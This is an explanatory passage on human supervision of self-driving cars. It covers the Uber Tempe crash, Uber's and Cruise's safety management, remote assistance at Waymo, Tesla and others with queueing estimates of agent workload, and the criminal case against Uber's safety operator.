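Uber is now also testing cars with no safety operator at all. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that Uber and its partner Nuro began these tests in the San Francisco Bay Area in November and plan to open the service to the public in early 2027.

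### Whether two people watch better than one

Caplinger and Beltran told Wired that they would never have taken their photographs with a second person in the car. The claim is believable, because few people would watch a television show at the wheel beside a colleague, although both had a motive to blame the company that fired them. Five days before the crash, an Uber manager had urged the company to restore the second operator.

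The objection to adding a second operator is that each person may leave the watching to the other. Suppose an operator working alone misses 20% of hazards. Two such operators would both miss the same hazard only 4% of the time if their lapses were unrelated. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 45%, together they miss about 20%, no better than one operator alone. These figures are invented, and they probably overstate how well the pair would do, because an empty road at midnight is dull for both people and their lapses are likely to coincide. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, can affect teams as well as individuals.

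Two of the Tesla crashes may be examples of this. In each, the car was stuck, the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator drove it into a fence or a barricade at less than 10 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel both times. If that is right, the monitor could reach the brake but did not prevent either crash, perhaps because someone else was driving.

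A second person can also distract the operator. One Chinese operator said that the engineer riding with him often had too much to do, and taught him some code so that he could help adjust the software.

Even an alert passenger has less time to react than a driver, because the passenger has to warn the driver before the driver can brake. In Tempe, the NTSB allowed an attentive driver 1.9 seconds to brake fully after the car left the curve, while the calculation from stopping distance gave about 2.7 seconds. If a tagger had taken one second to notice Herzberg and shout, and the operator another 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, the total of 2.5 seconds would have exceeded the NTSB's limit and used nearly all of the longer one, and a tagger looking at a laptop might not have seen her at all.

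The second person was therefore probably most useful for keeping the driver off the phone. Uber's old call-and-response routine suited that purpose well, because the tagger would notice within a minute or so if the driver stopped calling out hazards. When Uber restored two-person crews, it trained them to communicate with each other and gave the tablet to the person in the passenger seat. It also made that person a second lookout, who still had to look down to use the tablet.

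## Safety culture and safety management in the company

Uber's managers chose how many people rode in each car, how long they drove and how many miles they had to cover. The NTSB traced the weaknesses in those choices to the company's safety culture. The term comes from the nuclear industry. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster without defining it. Their later report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance".

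By this account, safety culture consists of a framework that managers set up and the way staff respond to it. For example, a ban on phones in test vehicles is part of the framework, and whether an operator working alone at night obeys it is part of the response.

A safety management system is a formal version of the framework. The US Federal Aviation Administration promoted a four-part model, which other transport industries adopted.

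| Part | What it involves | What it should do about an inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Rules, and named people responsible for them | Ban phones, and say who checks and how often |
| Risk management | Finding hazards and choosing safeguards, especially before a change | Predict that attention will fade, and add an alarm or a second person |
| Safety assurance | Checking that the safeguards work | Review footage of ordinary shifts and notice the glances |
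| Safety promotion | Training and communication | Make operators willing to report lapses early |

Assurance is the part of safety management most likely to find an operator who is not watching the road. But it depends on the other parts, because nobody will review footage regularly unless a policy assigns the task.

### Policy at Uber

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, employed more than 1,000 people. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, it had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations also carried out a safety manager's duties, but had no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for running the road tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

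Uber had eight company "norms" in place of a safety plan, and none of them mentioned safety. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* quotes one: "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter." This advice is reasonable for designing an app but less so for testing cars at 45 mph.

The NTSB also criticised Uber for putting its phone rule in a general booklet, so that operators never signed it separately. This seems a minor fault, because the Tempe operator had signed a promise to follow the booklet and posters at her workplace repeated the rule. Uber's written policies were also inconsistent about the penalty, which is a more serious problem. The phone policy provided for discipline "up to and including termination", while the disciplinary policy made dismissal the penalty for any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle.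 Uber dismissed only half of the 18 operators it caught breaking the rule.

Uber's drug policy required tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after a crash. Each site applied it differently, and only people who had started by May 2017 took the pre-hiring test. The Tempe operator joined in June and never took any of these tests. Her manager reached the scene soon after the fatal crash but did not ask her to take one. A police specialist saw no sign of impairment, and the NTSB ruled it out as a factor, so the missing tests did not cause the crash. They are still evidence that Uber did not reliably follow its own safety rules.

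### Risk management and the last safeguard

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, programmed its own software to hold back the brakes and removed the second operator. It had a reason for each decision, but all three left more for the remaining operator to catch. A risk assessment should have considered the decisions together.

If three safeguards each miss one hazard in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one hazard in a thousand. If a company removes two of them, it will miss one in ten. Real safeguards often fail together, so the benefit of having three is smaller than this, but a company that removes them one at a time can easily overlook how much protection it has lost.

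The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, partly to keep them vigilant. But it did not measure whether they stayed vigilant, so it could not tell whether its last safeguard was working.

### Assurance: footage that nobody watched

A camera in each of Uber's automated cars filmed the operator, and Uber said that managers checked the footage at random. It could not document how often they did so, and told the NTSB that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The Tempe operator's manager told investigators that he had never reviewed a video of her. Barentine, the trainer, told Wired that managers' regular checks and ride-alongs seemed to dwindle.

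One manager said Uber had not wanted operators to think "we were just spying on them". This is a fair concern, since people who feel watched may trust their managers less and report fewer problems. But the operators already knew about the cameras, and managers could have used the footage for coaching.

Checking the footage need not have taken long. Uber had 16 managers for 254 operators in Tempe. Watching five minutes of footage per operator each week would have taken about 21 hours in total, or about 80 minutes per manager. Five minutes of footage from the night of the crash would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the operator's inattention, because she was looking down several times a minute.

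Nobody knows how she behaved on earlier shifts. If she watched her phone like this on one shift in five, a manager who checked one shift a month would have had about a 67% chance of catching her during the nearly five months she worked alone. Weekly checks would have raised the chance to about 99%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and a lower one would reduce both chances, but frequent checks would have been a small burden compared with the risk.

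Managers also debriefed operators for 10 to 15 minutes after each shift. These debriefings could reveal software problems, but they were a poor way to detect inattention because operators do not remember all their lapses.

### Promotion: what Uber rewarded and punished

Uber paid bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The Tempe operator received one, although there is no evidence that anyone had checked whether she watched the road.

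The IAEA recommends rewarding good attitudes to safety and treating most errors as lessons. It accepts discipline for gross negligence or repeated failings, but warns managers against punishment that encourages people to hide errors. Uber's dismissal of Adam Caplinger, who had reported himself for using his phone, shows how these aims can conflict. Typing while the car drives itself through a city could well count as gross negligence, but colleagues who heard about his dismissal had a strong reason not to report themselves. Uber relied heavily on such reports because its managers rarely looked at the footage. Regular checks would have made strict punishment less damaging.

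### The Miller email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager who was about to leave for another job, sent Uber's executives an 890-word warning. According to Gizmodo, the recipients included the head of the self-driving division, its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers.

Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes Miller's call for "a culture rooted in safety". Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. He said several operators seemed badly vetted or trained, and that repeated violations rarely led to dismissal. Smart Cities Dive reports his complaint that Uber was slow to investigate incidents, including one in which a car mounted the pavement and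 drove along it. He asked for a second operator in each car and urged Uber to cut the fleet drastically.

Miller's figures are roughly consistent. He said that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles, which would mean about 22 collisions in four weeks at the 84,000 miles a week that Uber was claiming in late 2017. His other figure, a car damaged every other day, would mean about 14. Yet the NTSB's list of 37 crashes and incidents over 18 months averages only two a month. The NTSB counted only cars that were driving themselves, and Miller may have included damage by operators driving by hand. Some incidents may also never have reached the records Uber gave to investigators. A safety manager would have had to find out which explanation was right.

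Miller was leaving Uber and may have put his case as strongly as he could. But The Information, which published the email, checked his claims with current and former employees. Uber said its safety review after the crash covered the information in the email.

Five days was probably long enough to park some of the cars and put the existing operators in pairs, but too short to retrain them. The warning went to the people building and running the programme, and to their lawyers, because the division had no operational safety manager to receive it.

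### Reforms and the end of the division

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and commissioned an internal review and one by outside consultants. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had created a separate safety department and hired people with long experience of safety management, including one from aviation. The teams responsible for operational safety and training moved into this department, so they no longer answered to the managers who ran the tests.

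Uber also installed cameras that detected when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The system sounded a chime and sent a report to a manager, who reviewed the video. The Tempe operator's longest glances would surely have triggered it. Operators now signed the phone rule separately and retrained every year, and Uber's records showed regular drug tests. Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop, which would have given Miller a formal route for his warning.

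The NTSB approved of these changes but concluded that the new oversight of operators, together with the planned safety management system, only "begins to address" the faults. The system was still "in its infancy" in May 2019, and Uber expected to take another four or five years to finish it. Testing was also limited to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and operators are much easier to supervise carefully in a programme that small than in one with 40 cars running day and night. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete all four parts of the safety management system.

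*Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that Uber promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. That December, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a rival developer. It gave up the division about three years before it had planned to complete the system, and never showed whether its reforms would last in a large fleet under commercial pressure.

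### Cruise: what leaders knew and what they said

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a safety management system, according to General Motors' annual report for 2022. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing it of not disclosing the dragging.

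Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) released, draws on interviews with 88 people and more than 205,000 documents. The lawyers did not assess Cruise's safety processes, so the report is evidence about the company's leadership and internal communication but not about how safely it ran its cars.

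Information about the crash spread slowly within Cruise at first. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood showing that the car had moved after hitting the woman. He was told to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the images in the usual online channel, and the images entered the company's database at 2:23 am. A full video was available at 2:14 am, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28 am. An engineer had already told colleagues in the crisis channel at 3:45 am that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but one employee said that staff had abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

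More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials later that day. Senior leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. In the meetings, employees did not mention the dragging. They tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things.

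The lawyers were working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. They found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead, but Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. The lawyers' account of the delays and confusion inside the company rests largely on messages written at the time, which makes it more convincing than their view of the company's motives.

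The engineer Luu, who summarised the report, thinks the behaviour it condemns is normal in technology companies and Cruise was probably more open than most. If so, replacing a few leaders would not have been enough, because managers used to protecting a product's reputation would also have had to learn to volunteer bad news to regulators.

Uber had camera footage of its operators, but managers seldom looked at it. At Cruise, many people knew the important facts, but the company did not state them plainly to most of the officials who needed them. A safety management system has to deal with both problems, and Cruise's experience suggests that having one on paper is not enough.

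### Whether anyone can prove a bad safety culture

Critics can object that "safety culture" is too vague to prove or to punish. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, says that there is no universal definition and includes "the way we do things around here" among those it lists. The IAEA's advisers also acknowledged disagreement about the term's meaning. Like "complacency", the term can lead to circular reasoning, in which an investigator infers a bad culture from a crash and then uses that culture to explain the crash. It is also unclear whom a court should punish for an attitude that a thousand employees share.

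The IAEA replies that attitudes, though intangible, leave tangible evidence. It expected companies to respond to its advice with "But this is what we do already", so it added a list of questions they could use to examine themselves.

This reply works well against the charge of circular reasoning in Uber's case. An auditor could have found in February 2018, before the crash, that Uber had no safety manager, left checks undocumented and skipped drug tests.

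However, Uber might have passed an audit of its documents alone, because it had a phone rule, a drug policy and a practice of random video checks. An auditor who asked for the last month's video checks would have exposed the problem. The IAEA similarly warns that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

Punishment requires more justification than an audit finding. A court needs a particular act or omission, and usually proof that it caused the harm. The skipped drug tests do not meet the causation requirement. A claimant would have a stronger case by arguing that Uber had footage of its operators but rarely reviewed it, and so missed the chance to stop one from watching her phone. Safety culture may help to explain why so many omissions occurred together, but the omissions are a firmer basis for liability.

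### Standards that ask for evidence

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. An independent assessor then examines it. The standard is mainly for vehicles that need no human supervisor, but its method would also suit a test fleet. If a company claimed that its operators watch the road well enough to catch what the software misses, it would have to support the claim with gaze data from ordinary shifts and results from tests with injected faults. It would also have to choose a measure that would show if the claim stopped being true, perhaps the number of glances away from the road per hour that last longer than three seconds.

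UL 4600 does not specify how safe a vehicle must be, so a company can still set a low target, but the assessor can see the target and object to it. In 2021, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published guidance, also voluntary, on adapting a safety management system to test fleets.

UN Regulation No. 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, requires a carmaker to show the approval authority that it has a safety management system and follows it. The European Union applies a similar requirement to fully automated vehicles. A draft global regulation that a UN working party approved in January 2026 combines an audit of the management system with a safety case and continued monitoring on the road. In the United States, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme in January 2025 in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety management system and its safety case.

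These audits mostly concern vehicles that a company wants to sell or put into service. They may not cover a developer that tests its own prototypes with paid operators, as Uber did in 2018. The state's or country's conditions for testing then largely determine whether anyone outside the company asks to see its video checks, and Arizona set very few conditions.

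## Supervising vehicles from a distance

Companies that run driverless cars still employ people to assist the cars from offices. Managers can check on an office more easily than on 40 cars at night, and software can log everything the workers do. However, a remote worker sees the road only through the car's cameras, often gets involved only after something has gone wrong, and may belong to a small team that serves thousands of cars.

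### Advising, driving and monitoring

Seven developers, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), described their remote workers' jobs in letters to Senator Markey. The jobs differ in who controls the vehicle and how quickly the worker must respond.

| Work | Who controls the vehicle | How fast the worker must respond |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The automated driving system, which can reject advice | Within seconds to avoid holding up traffic, but the vehicle should stay safe if nobody answers |
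| Remote driving | The worker | As fast as a driver in the car, despite a delayed picture |
| Fleet monitoring | The automated driving system | As soon as a problem appears, even if no vehicle has reported it |

Aurora's workers only give advice, and if nobody answers, its trucks are supposed to pull safely off the road. Tesla allows remote driving, but only as a last resort and from a standstill. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

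Fleet monitoring carries the greatest risk of complacency, because the worker has to notice rare problems without a prompt. Waymo says it does not expect its agents to notice problems unprompted. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its workers monitor the fleet but become involved in a car's decisions only when the car sends a request for help. A car that misjudges a situation without detecting any uncertainty may never send one.

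### One request for help

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

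1. The car sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
2. Another vehicle passed the bus while the Waymo waited.
3. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not peculiar to remote workers.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, because the Waymo agents who hold foreign licences work overseas, and an ordinary delay would hardly matter when both the bus and the car were standing still. The agent's view may have been blocked, since three vehicles had recently driven through the lane between the bus and the car. The agent may also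 have hurried, because Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness.

The car's ability to reject advice did not help either. Developers describe this safeguard mainly as protection against physical dangers. Motional, for example, says its car will not follow a suggested path if it detects an object in the way. In Austin the lane ahead was clear, and the car's software had queried the agent because of its own uncertainty, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. A safer design might require a second opinion before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus moves again.

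The problem extends well beyond this one answer. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether a December 2025 software recall fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car.

Delay matters more when the scene is changing. Waymo's median one-way transmission time is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. The whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds", so distance accounts for only a small part of the delay. A pedestrian could step off the kerb in that time, so the car has to keep checking the road itself.

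Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 4 feet at 10 mph and 20 feet at 45 mph. Tesla's 10 mph limit therefore makes sense, though it doesn't help with objects the cameras cannot see.

### How many vehicles one worker can help

Suppose one worker helps 20 vehicles, each vehicle asks for help once an hour on average, and each request takes two minutes on average. The worker can handle 30 requests an hour and receives 20, so she is busy two thirds of the time. If the requests arrive at random and the handling times also vary randomly (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), the average wait before she starts on a request is:

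mean wait = requests per hour ÷ (capacity × spare capacity) = 20 ÷ (30 × 10) hours = 4 minutes

With 28 vehicles, her spare capacity falls from ten requests an hour to two, and the average wait rises to 28 minutes.

| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Mean wait, handling times vary | Mean wait, every request takes exactly two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
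| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 29 minutes |

The wait rises so steeply because the worker can't use her idle minutes to deal with later requests. If she is idle for ten minutes and then four cars need help at once, three of them still have to wait. At 30 vehicles she has no spare capacity, and under these assumptions the queue grows without limit.

The last column shows that variable handling times account for half the wait. The average wait also falls from 28 minutes to about 13.5 when two workers share requests from the same 56 vehicles. The calculation overstates the wait in a small fleet, because a car that is already waiting will not usually request help again. Waymo says its cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers, which would shorten the queue further.

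The assumption that requests arrive independently is the most dangerous. If all 20 vehicles requested help at the same time, the average wait would be 19 minutes and the longest 38, even though the worker received no more requests that hour than before.

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote agent. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who handles each car separately may clear one to move while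 another is still blocking it.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would send fewer requests to remote workers. This shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the software. Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote workers are and will withdraw robotaxis from service if necessary, which keeps humans checking the cars' decisions but means offering fewer rides.

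*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses queueing theory to estimate how many operators driverless taxis would need if they asked for help in groups. Even with batches of 500 requests, a fleet of 1,000 would need no more operators than cars, but a company that staffed for such batches could lose much of the saving from removing drivers. Driving vehicles remotely for whole trips takes far more people than answering occasional questions. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), six operators for every ten vehicles completed all the trips with almost no delay, but performance fell sharply with fewer operators.

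### What the worker can take in

The queueing formula assumes that a worker handles each request equally quickly, however many are waiting. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on helping automated vehicles through roadworks, tested people with parallel requests and different control interfaces. It draws on earlier work that identified the time lost switching between vehicles as a problem. Even a small loss can be serious when a worker is near full capacity. If switching adds 12 seconds to each two-minute request, 28 vehicles generate nearly 62 minutes of work an hour, so the worker can never catch up.

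Remote workers also lack the sound and physical sensations of driving, which would help them judge a situation. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment that replaced some visual information with touch. Participants monitored hazards through screens, a wearable vibrating device, or both. Hazards could appear in eight positions around a ground vehicle or 14 around an aircraft, and participants rated their awareness and workload after each trial.

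The participants in the experiment followed events as they unfolded, so their task was closer to fleet monitoring than to remote assistance. A Waymo agent joins partway through and has seconds to understand the scene, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to learn what the plant was doing. Rewinding the video helps the agent, but the car has to wait while the agent watches it.

### What companies have disclosed

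Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February 2026 to 4,488 by the end of November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If Waymo still had about 70 agents on duty, each would have covered 64 cars instead of 43.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help, so neither ratio shows how busy the agents are. At two minutes per request, 70 agents could handle at most 2,100 requests an hour, or 0.7 an hour for each car in the February fleet. At 30 seconds, they could handle 2.8 per car. Waymo says its interactions typically last seconds and that requests per mile have fallen, so the larger fleet may not need proportionately more agents, but outsiders cannot check this without the request rate.

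The companies were more open about where and when people work:

| Company | Location | Typical shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7¾ hours | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus lunch |
| Tesla | Texas and California | 7½ hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus lunch |
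| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 9 hours | Agents can log out when tired |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. Only agents in the United States deal with collisions and the police. All agents must recertify every six months, and Waymo gives 45% of them a random drug and alcohol test every three months. Motional's agents work in Las Vegas and train for about 60 days.

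Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, three times as long as Uber allowed its operators to spend in the driver's seat after the Tempe crash. The comparison is a little unfair because remote assistants do not have to watch a road continuously. But a worker waiting for occasional requests at 4 am could still develop passive fatigue, and would have to answer the next request quickly and correctly.

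On paper, supervision of remote workers looks stronger than supervision was at Uber. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach, records workers' screens and has managers observe them during shifts. Waymo logs every interaction and had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme in 2025.

### Crashes involving remote workers

Tesla's reports to NHTSA include crashes that happened while a remote worker was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) quotes the first three:

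| Date and place | What the remote driver did | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Drove into a construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Left a dead-end road, crossed a grassy slope and hit a tree stump | 2 mph |

In all three cases, the automated system already needed help when the worker took over. Tesla described the stump as "hidden", which suggests that the remote driver could not see it. A driver in the car might have missed it too, but could have got out to look. Hitting the fence and the barricade is harder to excuse, though the reports do not show whether delay, a poor view or carelessness was to blame.

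Crash reports leave out remote interventions that succeeded, so Electrek's observation that every reported intervention ended in a collision does not show how often interventions fail. Tesla does not disclose how often its workers drive remotely. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report their fleet size or mileage, so the reports alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate.

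Crash reports can obscure the remote worker's role. The reporting form has a field for the type of driver, but Tesla did not enter a remote operator there until the Houston crash, so a search of that field would have missed the other two crashes. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 crashes for NHTSA and sorted them by whether a safety driver was aboard, with no category for remote workers. Such a category would now be useful, because 89% of the crashes involving cars and other light vehicles in the first half of 2025 had no safety driver.

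Remote assistants usually have no chance to prevent a collision. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that an agent in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. It would make no sense to blame that agent for the collision, whereas the agent in the school bus case gave an answer that the car acted on.

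### Responsibility for advice

Remote drivers do the job that traffic law expects of a driver, so one who steers into a fence has done that job badly. A remote assistant's legal position is less clear. If a child had run out from behind the Austin bus and the Waymo had hit her, a court would have had to decide whether the agent owed her a driver's duty of care, a lesser duty to answer the vehicle's questions carefully, or no duty. Koopman's view that remote workers are in effect drivers would favour the first answer, while Waymo's description of its agents as advisers would favour one of the other two.

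Causation could also be disputed. The agent could argue that the car made the final decision and that its designers should not have let a one-word answer release it. The company could reply that the car had stopped correctly and would have stayed there without that answer. Both arguments could be right. One wrong answer, given within seconds and from a limited view, is also weak evidence of a gross deviation from reasonable care. The prosecution's case would be stronger if the logs showed that the agent had answered without looking at the video.

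Holding a remote agent responsible is harder when the agent works in another country. If an agent in the Philippines carelessly gave a vehicle an answer that caused a death in Austin, Texas might claim jurisdiction, but its prosecutors would normally need the Philippine government to extradite the agent and might need its help to collect evidence there. Texas could not revoke a Philippine driving licence. Waymo oversees its agents abroad through outside vendors, so a claimant might first have to establish which company was responsible for the agent. An American court would still have jurisdiction over Waymo itself.

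Germany and Japan have tried to define such duties by statute, through the roles of technical supervisor and remote supervisor respectively. In the United States, Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office also announced plans for a bill on remote workers' location, qualifications, transmission delays and reporting. A rule on location would make workers easier to bring to court, but it would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, which came from a worker in Michigan.

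## Criminal charges against the supervisor

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator in the Tempe crash, was much easier to prosecute than a remote agent would be, because she was in Arizona, with a brake pedal in front of her and a camera pointed at her face. The case still took more than five years and ended in a plea bargain, so no jury decided how closely a supervisor must watch an automated vehicle to avoid committing a crime.

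### From the roadside to the plea

At first, the police seemed unlikely to blame Vasquez. According to Wired, an officer told her on the night of the crash that a criminal case was only a "hypothetical possibility". Tempe's police chief said soon afterwards that the crash would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a person was driving. In late May 2018, the streaming company Hulu reported that Vasquez's personal phone had begun playing the talent show *The Voice* after 9:16 pm and stopped at 9:59, a minute after the crash. About a month later, police released their finding that the crash was "entirely avoidable".

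The county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, who was handling the case for Maricopa County, decided in March 2019 not to charge Uber and urged police to investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). A Maricopa County grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in August 2020. KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020) reports that she pleaded not guilty and had to wear an ankle monitor. The offence carries at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. Prosecutors alleged that she committed it with a "dangerous instrument", and according to Wired she faced four to eight years.

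A grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side. It decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. In 2021, Kratter and Morrison asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued that prosecutors had misled the jurors and withheld "clearly exculpatory" evidence, which is evidence strong enough to deter jurors from finding probable cause. The lawyers also said that the jurors had voted to indict by the slimmest margin.

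A judge denied the motion, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* (2022). The lawyers repeated their complaints in a letter to the county attorney in June 2022, and her office replied that the judge had already ruled on them. The ruling allowed the indictment to stand but did not establish whose account of the evidence was true, which would have been a matter for the trial.

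Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 instead of going to trial, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

### Why endangerment is the lesser offence

Vasquez's guilty plea to endangerment looks like an odd compromise, because the offence requires a more blameworthy state of mind than negligent homicide, yet she received a much lighter sentence than she had faced. Negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, while endangerment requires recklessness, which means knowing about the risk and disregarding it. Justia's *13-1201. Endangerment; classification* (2023) defines the offence as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death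 or physical injury.

The explanation is that Arizona grades these offences by their result as well as by the state of mind:

| State of mind | If the conduct causes a death | If it only creates a risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Criminally negligent | Negligent homicide | No general offence |
| Reckless | Manslaughter | Endangerment |

Endangerment is less serious because it does not require a death. On paper, Vasquez admitted recklessness, a more culpable state of mind than the criminal negligence alleged in the indictment. Under another section of the code, reproduced by Justia, proof of recklessness also establishes criminal negligence. Prosecutors therefore gave up only the allegation that she had caused Herzberg's death.

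The plea is weak evidence of what Vasquez was thinking. She was choosing between a bargain and the possibility of years in prison, and people in that position may accept a legal description that fits them badly. If months of uneventful driving had made her less aware of the risk, negligence would describe her better.

### The prosecution's argument

Since there was no trial, the best record of the prosecution's argument is the grand jury testimony that Kratter and Morrison quote, together with what prosecutors said in court. It has four premises:

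1. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and take over if the system failed.
2. She was watching a television show on her phone instead.
3. This was a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have done.
4. If she had been watching the road, Herzberg would not have died.

The defence hardly disputed that Vasquez had to watch the road, but argued that she had other duties too. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. Kratter and Morrison claim that Uber also required operators to follow messages on Slack, a workplace chat application, and reprimanded those who did not respond promptly. They say Uber allowed operators to look away for up to five seconds at a time for such tasks.

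If Uber did allow supervisors to look away briefly for work, a single glance would be much harder to treat as a crime. Vasquez's downward glances averaged 2.56 seconds, according to Wired, and the last one before the crash lasted about five. But her longest glance was more than five times the supposed limit. Permission for brief glances also doesn't imply that she could spend a third of the trip looking down.

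### Which phone she was looking at

The defence's most direct challenge concerned the television show. Vasquez had two phones in the car, and there are three accounts of where they were and what she was looking at:

| Account | Personal phone, which was streaming the show | Work phone | What she was looking at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez to the NTSB, April 2018 | In her purse, behind her | On the passenger seat | Uber's tablet |
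| Police and prosecutors | Near her right knee | Not part of their argument | The show |
| Defence lawyers, 2021 | On the passenger seat | Near her right knee | Work messages on Slack |

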